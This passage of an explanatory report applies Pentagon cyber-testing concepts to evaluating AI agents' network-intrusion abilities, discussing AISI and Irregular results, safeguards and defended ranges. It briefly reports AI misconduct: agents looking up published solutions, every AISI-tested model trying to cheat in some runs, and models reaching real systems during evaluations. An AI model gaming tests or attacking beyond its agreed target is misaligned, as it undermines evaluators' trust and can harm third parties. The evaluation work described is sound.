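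The gap between the stages is useful because two agents with the same unassisted score can pose different risks. Imagine a second agent that succeeds in 4 of 20 runs with full help and 3 of 20 without it. Both agents score 15% unassisted, but the first would be much more dangerous if a disgruntled employee gave it a map and a password, because the second lacks the skill to use them.

White cards can show at which stage the defenders stop attacks. Suppose the agent got inside the network in 5 of the 20 defended runs and finished the attack in 3 of those, or 15% of all runs. In the other 15 runs, the evaluators use a white card to give it an inside account, and it finishes 9. Once inside, it has finished 12 of 20 attacks, or 60%, compared with 70% when the defenders were only logging. The defenders are therefore stopping most attacks at the entrance and relatively few afterwards. For a company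 worried about stolen passwords, the 60% is more relevant than the 15%.

The nine assisted finishes still don't count as successes in the second stage. An agent that was given an account is also in a somewhat different position from one that broke in. Its failed attempts may have alerted the defenders, and it may have missed information that a successful intruder would have found while breaking in.

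### What experiments show about help and defenders

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested how help affected late-2025 models in a simulated company network running Windows. In one scenario, the agents started from a compromised computer and had to read a protected file on another machine. In some runs they followed an expert's nine-step plan, in others they received only the goal, and in a third group they wrote their own plan before starting.

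With the expert plan, GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps. Given only the goal, it completed 2 of the 10 steps it set itself. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 9 of 9 to 5 of 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 9 of 9 to 16 of 20. The plan made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 3 of 9 steps with it and 4 of 11 without it.

These fractions are only a rough guide to the value of help. The agents wrote their own lists of steps, so an agent could improve its score by including easy ones. Mamun and colleagues also reported only the best run in each setting. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 steps in its own plan and failed to get an administrator's credentials, but read the file by another route. Evaluators comparing the two stages should judge both by the same final goal and treat an expert's plan as advice rather than as a marking scheme.

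*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the attacker's information the same and added AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, received an entry address but no map or internal passwords. On a simulated network of 30 computers, it captured 20 of 30 flags without defenders and between 18 and 21 with a defending agent on one computer. It captured none when every computer had a defender or when one defender controlled them all.

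The zeros are less impressive than they look because the defenders had set the firewalls to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would stop the intruder but couldn't operate, because its customers and staff couldn't reach the servers either. A Pentagon test would reveal this problem because it includes users trying to carry out a mission, and their failure counts as a mission effect even if the defenders caused it. An AI evaluation with live defenders also needs users, who could be simple programs that log in and place orders throughout the run.

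Results also depend on the quality of the defender. On a more complex company network, Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of compromised computers by 45%. When a smaller model defended the same network, the attacker took 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defense. In these tests, the defenders had administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. A second-stage score is therefore hard to interpret unless evaluators report who defended the network, and with what information and head start.

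An improvement in undefended tests may not carry over to defended ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A developer that ran only the cooperative stage could see a large improvement and miss that evasion, one of the skills needed for the adversarial stage, had hardly changed.

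### How large the computing budget should be

AISI and Irregular found in early 2026 that many cyber evaluations stopped too soon. Each tested recent models on a selection of private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of the agent acting and reading the result. Both also used software that condensed the record of earlier work so the model could keep track of a long attempt.

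AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra budget. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

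In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. Going from 30% to 35% would then require about another 50 million tokens per attempt.

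Token budgets also affect estimates of the longest tasks an agent can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks use more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens budgeted.

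The first stage should therefore establish how much budget the agent can use. Evaluators can raise the limit until the success rate stops rising, and AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea. Reaching that plateau may take a very large budget. When AISI ran Mythos Preview on its ranges with 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at the limit, so the scores there are a lower bound on what the model can do.

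The second stage needs a token budget at least as large as the first, because an agent without a map has to use tokens to explore the network. Suppose an agent needs 20 million tokens to reach the database with a map and 60 million without one. With a limit of 30 million, it would succeed only with the map, and evaluators might conclude that it couldn't explore a network. With a limit of 100 million, it would succeed in both stages.

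The cost is manageable for single tasks. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each run in the invented example cost $20, a success would cost about $22 with full help and $133 against active defenders.

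Cost per success can also help evaluators choose a budget limit. It is high when budgets are so small that almost every run fails, and usually falls as larger budgets let more runs succeed. It eventually rises again as agents spend more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but evaluators looking for the limit of an agent's ability may need to allow a much larger one.

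### What the pause for repairs would become

In defense testing, the owner repairs the system under test between the stages. In an AI intrusion assessment, the system under test is the agent, so the equivalent would be to make the agent a better attacker, which is a reasonable description of elicitation. If an agent fails because the scaffold garbles its commands, evaluators should fix the scaffold before drawing conclusions about the model.

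Such faults are common. In Mamun and colleagues' tests, agents needed four attempts to prepare a computer for the attack, partly because Windows couldn't parse the commands they sent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial training network, and eight runs ended early because connections dropped or software hung. Counting those eight as model failures would have been a serious mistake.

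Evaluators can also use the pause to repair the network. If first-stage runs reveal an accidental shortcut or a server that crashes, evaluators should fix it before the second stage. They should leave the intended weaknesses in place. If they patched every flaw the agent used, as a weapon's owner would, the second stage would test the agent on a harder network and the two scores would no longer be comparable.

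Developers may want to use the pause between stages to train the model to refuse attacks or to remove dangerous knowledge. They should wait until both stages are finished, because a retrained model is a new system under test. After testing the newer Mythos Preview, AISI warned that abilities can jump sharply without a new model release. Under OPTEVFOR's approach, a tested weapon may not need another test if the program office hasn't fixed known faults, no other changes have opened new attack paths, and no new threats have appeared. A new version of a model would rarely qualify for this exemption.

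When an AI agent attacks real software, the flaws it finds can be repaired as they would be after any other security test. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use current products with no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. Irregular is reporting these to the companies and organisations responsible for the products. Once fixes are released, the same attacks should fail on the updated versions, so evaluators need to keep a copy of the old software to compare a later model fairly.

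### Keeping answers out of the second stage

The Pentagon deliberately passes information from the cooperative assessment to the red team. AI evaluators who want to measure unassisted ability have to prevent that transfer, and restarting the agent isn't enough because the people who build its scaffold remember what worked in the first stage. If the attack route runs through a backup server, for example, they might add an instruction to check backup servers early, unintentionally giving the agent a hint.

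Agents can also find answers on their own. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' runs, the agent captured 19 of 27 flags on the commercial training network, but it had looked up published solutions. The researchers voided the run and could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate. They also kept the attacking and defending agents on separate machines with separate files, so neither could read the other's instructions.

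Evaluators can reduce the problem by reversing the Pentagon's order. They could tune the scaffold on a practice network, freeze it, and then run the agent unassisted on a network it has never seen. They would then restore the account, the map and the hints one at a time to find out why the agent failed in earlier runs. A human red team can't easily work this way because it would remember the network from one run to the next.

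Running the cooperative stage first still makes sense for a model that evaluators expect to be weak. If the model fails all 20 runs with full help and a generous budget, its true success rate in that setup is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. An expensive second stage with live defenders would then be hard to justify, unless the assisted runs failed because the plan was bad. That possibility is another reason to let agents depart from the plan.

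### Whether an agent needs reconnaissance supplied

The Pentagon supplies reconnaissance partly to save time. That reason is weaker for an AI agent, which can scan a network for hours at little cost. At AISI's average of $10 per run, a hundred attempts would cost about $1,000, though long attacks on a full cyber range could cost more. Evaluators can often pay for the tokens an agent needs to do its own reconnaissance.

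Giving an agent information about the network is still useful for finding out why it stopped. On Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' 30-computer network, the attacker in the run without a defender missed 10 flags because it never discovered the connection that led to the databases. The result doesn't show whether it could have captured those flags if it had known about the connection. Repeating the run with that one hint would test this.

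More tokens also can't replace every kind of preparation. A patient intruder may wait weeks for an administrator to log in, learn when the night shift changes, or befriend an employee online. An agent in a two-day test has no time for this, and a simulated company may have no employees to befriend. Evaluators should give the agent information that would take months or human contact to obtain, and let it find anything a scan would reveal.

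## Which AI evaluations are developmental tests, and which operational?

Most AI intrusion assessments published in 2026 are developmental tests by the Pentagon's definitions. They measure what an agent can do in conditions that evaluators control, usually with the developer's help. AISI's Zero Energy test, whose results appeared in December 2026, came closer to an operational test because AISI designed the network to resist attack and did not deliberately leave a way in. But nobody defended the network during the runs, and the agent wasn't the publicly available version.

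### Two kinds of test

Developmental testers look for engineering faults under controlled conditions, while operational testers check whether typical users can do their jobs with the system under realistic conditions. An operational test uses the version that goes into service, rather than a prototype or a copy with some features switched off.

*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) illustrates developmental cyber testing with an invented emergency response system that has a central cloud hub, a gateway for the emergency vehicles, and terminals for the staff. Planners rate each route into the system from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and for the enemy's skill at using it. The terminals' USB ports score 4 for enemy skill but 1 for feasibility, because they are disabled and filled with epoxy. The gateway vendor's supply chain scores 5 on both, so testing it is more urgent.

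An operational test of the same system would have ordinary dispatchers use it to send ambulances to calls while a red team attacked it. Testers would measure how late the ambulances arrived.

In AI intrusion assessment, the system under test is an agent whose job is to break into a network, and its users are people who want to break in. An operational test would give a realistic attacker the version of the model such a person could obtain, and have them use it to attack a working network with its staff on duty. A developmental test can use any version of the model and any target that helps testers answer an engineering question, such as whether the agent can find a new flaw in a database.

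### From six phases to a cycle

The Pentagon's old guidebook divided cyber testing into six numbered phases. In the July 2025 briefing, Standard announced "No more six phases" and described a loop of "Test-Fix-Test". The likely reason is that, in the words of the briefing's summary, "Software is never done, cyber risk never ends." A program that releases software every month never finishes mapping the routes into its system. If testers map the routes in March and an April release adds a connection to a supplier, the map is wrong before the red team arrives. Under the new process, testers of a business system revisit the threat assessment and the attack routes at each of five stages.

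AI products change at least as quickly. A developer may retrain a model or tighten its filters within weeks of a test, and outsiders can build a better scaffold without telling anyone. A single evaluation before launch therefore goes out of date.

In integrated testing, developmental and operational testers share an event, which saves money and lets operational testers see problems early. It doesn't replace a dedicated operational test, for two reasons. Engineers may stop to repair a fault during a shared event, changing the system partway through. The builder's specialists may also operate the system, and they know which menus to avoid. In a dedicated operational test, the system stays unchanged, ordinary users operate it, and an independent agency judges the result.

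AI evaluators who share runs with a developer face the same trade-off. If the developer's engineers improve the scaffold halfway through 20 runs, the evaluators learn something about elicitation, but they don't get a success rate for either version of the agent.

### When a range can replace the real network

Operational testers should normally work in the real setting, so they need advance approval to use a cyber range instead. For systems under its oversight, DOT&E can decide whether to approve this when it reviews the test plan. The range must also go through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the range matches its design. Validation checks that it resembles the real network closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the range for a particular use.

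A cyber range can be good enough for one use and not for another. A copy of a ship's network with the right software but no crew could show whether an intruder can reach the engine controls, but not how soon a tired engineer would notice the intrusion.

AI evaluators generally have no outside official to accredit their ranges. The same organisation often commissions the range, runs the agents and interprets the results. It could still publish a short statement of what the range represents, who checked it, and which conclusions the range is too simple to support.

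### Irregular's three suites

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three suites, which range from narrow exercises to attacks on real products. Atomic Challenges has 22 short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which an agent must plan an attack, carry it out and recover from setbacks. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, in which Irregular plants no flaws and prescribes no attack path.

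| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber: all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

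GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long scenarios and on 20 of the 22 atomic challenges. It averaged 100% in two of the three atomic categories, so the two challenges it never solved must have been in the third, evasion.

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the lower three grades didn't predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Only results on the Elite grade clearly differed from the rest. A score of "39% of Hard" therefore doesn't place a model on a scale of increasing difficulty.

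Atomic Challenges are the most developmental of the three because each isolates a skill. CyScenarioBench tests whether an agent can combine skills. FrontierCyber has the most realistic targets, since people already use these products, but Irregular still adjusted at least one of them for the test. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which contains such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. An operational test would have left the sandbox on, but switching it off is sensible in a developmental test because it shows whether the agent can exploit the engine even if it can't escape the sandbox.

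GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in a widely used open-source database, which Irregular reproduced in several release lines, including the latest. This result applies more directly outside the test environment, although an attacker would still need network access to a vulnerable server. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

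### Zero Energy

On AISI's Zero Energy range, an agent has to compromise the whole simulated office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers also used threat modelling, working out who might attack and how before choosing the defenses.

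AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the Zero Energy range was meant to test whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit an attack path that nobody had planted. An earlier range, The Last Ones, had a deliberate weak route, so AISI knew an attack was possible. AISI did not know this about Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret.

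GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both found a way:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

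GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate in this setup is probably at least 78%, at 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower limit is 76%. The success counts therefore can't separate the two models, but the other columns show that, at the median, the newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network wasn't open to just any capable agent. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

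The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets is compatible with these results, in which GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network in every completed run. A network contains many products, accounts and settings, and an intruder needs only one workable route through them. Such a route can exist even when the software is excellent, because the company may have connected it badly.

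### Limits of the Zero Energy result

A misconfiguration let the agents start with access to more of the internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes this as effectively a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The mistake worked like a white card. The 23 successes show that the Astra models could get from that position to their goal, but not that either model could have broken in from the internet.

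Verification should catch this kind of error. Experts can approve a sound design and still miss a wrong setting in the finished network. AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

The mistake also affects how well the test supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. AISI says the results support that rating, in particular its criterion of a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The runs began partway through such an attack, so they don't fully support the criterion. GPT-6 Astra could plausibly manage the first part too, since Irregular's results show that it found new flaws in real products. A test that started outside the network would be better evidence.

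The range had automated security controls but no security team to monitor it and respond. An agent could therefore act conspicuously without anyone investigating, and AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search. The agents had no internet access, which real attackers would have.

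KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's caution that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards, though it says such attacks would probably be detectable.

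AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might reveal more, but not for their success rate against a real company. A model that succeeds in every run on an undefended range may do much worse once defenders start disconnecting machines.

### Which version of a model is production-representative?

The Pentagon's adversarial assessment requires a weapon to be production-representative. To meet that standard, an AI agent must have the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), safeguards and tools as the released product.

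Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card, its safety report, on 17 November. The checkpoint may have been close to the final one, but AISI ran it with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

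Those safeguards may make a large difference. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how often a complete attack would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. But if an intrusion needed three such requests to succeed in a row, the chance would be below 0.1%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors high-risk users. The best way to measure the success rate of a complete attack is to run one with the safeguards on.

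There is also more than one production version. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the August launch of a similar version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vetted defenders, many of whom had found that ordinary models refused too much of their work.

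Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model together with its harness (another word for the scaffold), its tools and its autonomy, and that testing models in isolation understates the danger. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity consulting, so it has an interest in an alarming conclusion. But AISI found that scaffolds can change scores substantially, which supports the argument for testing the model and its scaffold together.

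A production-representative test therefore depends on whose use of the model it represents:

| User | What the test should use |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | The launched model with its safeguards on, and tools that anyone can add |
| Approved security specialist | The more permissive version, with the developer's monitoring |
| Criminal with an open-weight model | A model anyone can download, with its safeguards removed, and a public attack framework |
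| Someone who has stolen a leading model or got past its safeguards | The leading model with safeguards off, and the best available scaffold |

Zero Energy comes closest to the last row. It is a realistic test of a dangerous but uncommon user.

### Who is the typical user?

In autumn 2026, the typical attacker with an AI agent was probably closer to the criminal with an open-weight model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's account of incidents across several sectors. The attackers combined frameworks made for red teams with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Artex, the framework getting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new.

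An operational test of that user would pair a cheap open model with a public framework and run them against an ordinary, imperfectly maintained network with its usual staff. The result would be more useful than a score on Zero Energy to a hospital deciding what to fix.

A test with typical users would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a new AI model. The Pentagon tests weapons with typical users because a rifle that only experts can fire is of little use to an army. But a few expert users could do much of the harm from a dangerous AI capability, so evaluators also need to know what the best-equipped attacker could achieve.

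By next year, typical attackers may also have capabilities that only the best-equipped have today. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects comparable cyber capability to reach open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. If that estimate is right, a test of a leading model with its safeguards off also forecasts what ordinary criminals will soon be able to use.

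### Tests with active defenders

Defenders can detect an intrusion and still fail to stop it. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, by the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a human red team's attack on an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The defenders found evidence of the team's first moves but failed to act promptly on the malicious traffic. The team went on to take over the domain, which controls accounts and permissions across the network, and to reach sensitive business systems. CISA criticised the organisation for relying too heavily on software that monitors individual computers and for having too little protection in the network itself.

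The NCSC's remark that AI attacks would probably be detectable is therefore only partly reassuring. Suppose a company's staff need 24 hours to notice an intrusion and isolate the affected machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have finished about nine hours before they acted, while GPT-6 Astra's would have needed almost 19 more hours. Both models succeeded on the undefended range, but against these defenders the faster model might succeed and the slower one fail.

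Most of the 2026 AI tests with active defenders used other AI agents as the defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company says the defender prevented every attack in several "military-grade" setups. Alias Robotics sells security technology, and its figures may overlap with those of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The results also need the same check that ordinary users could still reach the network.

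A test that gives the defending AI agent full administrator rights could also overstate how well a real company would do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company might not let an agent change its firewall, for example, because a mistake could shut down the payroll system.

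Irregular's evasion challenges are a partial substitute, because they isolate one of the skills an agent needs against a defended network. They don't show how an agent changes its plan after a defender resets a password or takes a server offline.

None of these tests put a leading model against human defenders on a hardened network while ordinary users tried to work. Such a test would be hard to repeat, because a human defense team would remember the first attack, and 12 comparable runs might need 12 teams. Each team would also have to work in shifts if runs lasted 15 to 43 hours. A cheaper plan would use automated defenders for most runs and human teams for a few, to check whether the automated ones behave realistically. Evaluators would need to record whether a person, an AI agent or ordinary security software stopped each attack, because commercial security software often blocks threats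 by itself. An update to that software during the test could also change the result.

### Do real incidents count as operational evidence?

Real intrusions involve conditions that the ranges lack, including employees at work, defenders who may be asleep, and years of badly documented network changes. A confirmed break-in by an AI agent is strong evidence that such a break-in is possible. Booz Allen lists several recent cases, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025 and said was almost entirely the work of AI. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. Martin reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so some real networks are probably easier targets than Zero Energy.

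Incidents are much worse for estimating how often agents succeed. If three hospitals report break-ins, nobody but the attackers knows how many others the agent tried. The stealthiest break-ins may never be discovered, and few victims report failed attacks. Investigators may not know which model the attackers used or how much a person helped. When an agent escapes from a test, its developer or evaluator has better records, but probably didn't set it up the way a criminal would.

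A lack of incidents is weak evidence too. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen comparably. By late November, the NCSC had described a marked rise in attacks since September. The quiet summer therefore did not show that agents were harmless. Attackers may have needed time to adopt tools that already worked.

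Evaluators can still use incidents to make their tests more realistic. Investigators could share the attacker's tools, starting access and apparent level of human help, the state of the victim's network, and how long its staff took to respond. An evaluator could then recreate those conditions on a range and run the agent 20 times to estimate its success rate, which a single incident can't show.

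## Can an AI agent be graded against certified human red teams?

Comparing an AI agent with a certified red team is useful, but certified teams are a poor standard for grading it. Certification authorizes a team to attack the Pentagon's live networks, and skill is only part of the requirements. Certified teams also differ from one another, and DOT&E has reported for years that they fall short of the state attackers they imitate.

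### How a red team earns its licence

Instruction 8585.01 (DoD, 2024) sets out three steps for approving a red team. The head of a military service or agency nominates a group, which can include military staff, civilians and contractors. The National Security Agency (NSA) then evaluates the group against a handbook and a set of scoring metrics. Its evaluators consider whether the group can imitate a cyber adversary, and whether it can do so "with minimal risk" while crossing from one military network to another. They send a recommendation to US Cyber Command, which accredits the group and so authorises it to make those crossings.

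Even an accredited team needs authorisation from the official responsible for a network to access it for each event. Cyber Command can ask for the evidence behind a team's tools, and the team must report significant changes in its staff.

Every red team must perform three roles unless the department's chief information officer grants a waiver. As a tester, it attacks a system that the department is buying, and may work openly with the system's owner. As an assessor, it imitates an enemy attacking a live network, and only a few trusted insiders know what it is doing. As an aggressor, it plays the enemy in a military exercise, copying a particular attacker's methods where it can, at a pace that suits the trainees.

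A team's results depend on the role it was playing. An aggressor team may rightly slow down so that trainees can practise, but its time to reach the target would then be a misleading benchmark for an AI agent running at full speed.

The certificate is also a poor measure of skill. A competent, careful team could pass where a brilliant one that kept crashing servers should fail. Teams that pass may also differ widely in skill. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* quotes a March 2020 audit by the department's Inspector General, which found "component-specific approaches" to staffing, training and building tools. The 2024 instruction, partly a response to that audit, calls for minimum training standards and a common process for developing tools, which may have narrowed the differences.

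An AI agent could easily be skilled but reckless. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs, and an agent that attacks machines outside the agreed target would be a bad candidate for certification however skilled it was. Evaluators should judge conduct separately from skill, so that recklessness doesn't lower the score for a dangerous ability.

### How far red teams fall short of state attackers

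Executive Gov reported that after more than 50 assessments in fiscal 2018, DOT&E found that its red teams still lagged behind the most advanced attackers. Three years later, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies knew about those attackers with what the teams could imitate, and listed the most frequent shortcomings in the fiscal 2021 edition of *Cyber Assessment Program*, its annual account of its cyber assessments of military commands. The teams had too little time on the network, limited tools and deficient techniques. They also worked under unrealistic rules of engagement, and nobody had planned their attacks as a single campaign from start to finish.

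DOT&E's fiscal 2022 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* still described "a large gap". DOT&E explained that much of the intelligence on advanced attackers was too highly classified for the teams to use fully. Private companies were also hiring away the best operators with higher pay and the chance to work from home. By fiscal 2023, according to that year's edition, the teams had lost many of their mid-level and master-level operators, and replacing them would take many years.

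DOT&E still described a shortage in its latest annual report, published in March 2026. In the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office called for more trained red teams to meet rising demand, and for testers with more expertise in cloud systems, radio links, unusual network protocols, and the use of AI in attack and defense.

Hiring better hackers would close only part of the gap between red teams and real adversaries, because exercise rules also limit what the teams can do. Commanders decide how long a team may stay on a network and how much disruption it may cause, and in fiscal 2022 DOT&E complained that exercises seldom permitted realistic effects because training goals came first. A certified team's result in an exercise may therefore understate both the team's skill and the danger from a real enemy. Comparing that result with an unrestricted AI agent's would partly measure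 the effect of the restrictions.

Time makes a large difference, and most exercises and tests last one or two weeks. DOT&E therefore also sponsors longer operations, in which teams explore quietly and then pass their access to the team playing the enemy in a later exercise. DOT&E said a shortage of planners and operators made these operations "more 'part-time' than persistent" in fiscal 2021. One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams across several theatres. DOT&E counted six such operations in fiscal 2025.

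Red teams also fail for reasons unrelated to their own weaknesses. In fiscal 2022, at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams couldn't break in or move around, even when given access. An AI agent that succeeded on one of those networks would have outperformed the red teams there, but it still wouldn't have matched a state that could spend years on the same target and bribe someone who works there.

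### Threat tiers as grades

Evaluators could instead grade the agent against descriptions of attackers. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, proposed six tiers of attackers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in Tier I exploit known flaws with other people's tools, and those in Tier II can write their own tools to do so. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new flaws, and those in Tier IV work in organised, well-funded teams. States in Tier V create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before the customer receives it. States in Tier VI combine cyberattacks with the rest of their military and intelligence power.

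*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, grades operations instead of attackers. It has five levels of operational capacity (OC), which RAND defined to help AI companies protect their models from theft:

| Level | Kind of operation | Comparable effort | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with general computing skills, for several days | $1,000 |
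| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person skilled in security, for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a top state institution | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion |

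The Pentagon doesn't use either scale to grade its red teams, and Instruction 8585.01 contains no threat tiers. For operational tests, the interim guidebook of February 2025 specifies an advanced threat for every system, including minor ones. This gives red teams a standard to aim for, but no intermediate grades for those that fall short.

Tiers do have practical advantages. RAND pairs each operational level with a level of security that should probably stop it, so a company that knew an agent was "OC3" could look up the protection it needed. A government official deciding whether to restrict a model would also find one grade easier to use than a dozen test scores.

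Both ladders assume that skill, money, patience and access rise together. They usually do in human organisations, because a group with the money to look for new flaws also has time to wait. AI agents don't fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network at a median cost of $429, which is within the budget of an amateur attacker on RAND's ladder. In Irregular's tests it found unknown flaws in widely used software, which is a Tier III or IV ability on the Defense Science Board's ladder. But nobody has shown that it can stay hidden for a year, and it can't physically enter a site.

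Evaluators who graded Astra by its best skill would credit it with the patience and connections of a professional team. They would rank it as an amateur if they used its weakest skill, because it cannot perform physical tasks. An average would overstate some of its abilities and understate others.

A tier is more informative when it describes a person using the agent. A Tier II criminal who can write simple tools but has never found a new flaw might use a model like Astra to find one. The criminal would then be doing one part of a Tier IV team's work without the team's funding, but would still have to supply any physical access. Evaluators could test this by giving ordinary attackers the agent and seeing which kinds of work they could do that they couldn't do before.

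### OpenAI's threshold and expert hours

AI companies and evaluators use their own measures, most of which don't involve red teams. OpenAI uses named capability levels, the highest of which is "Critical". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert judgment. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below.

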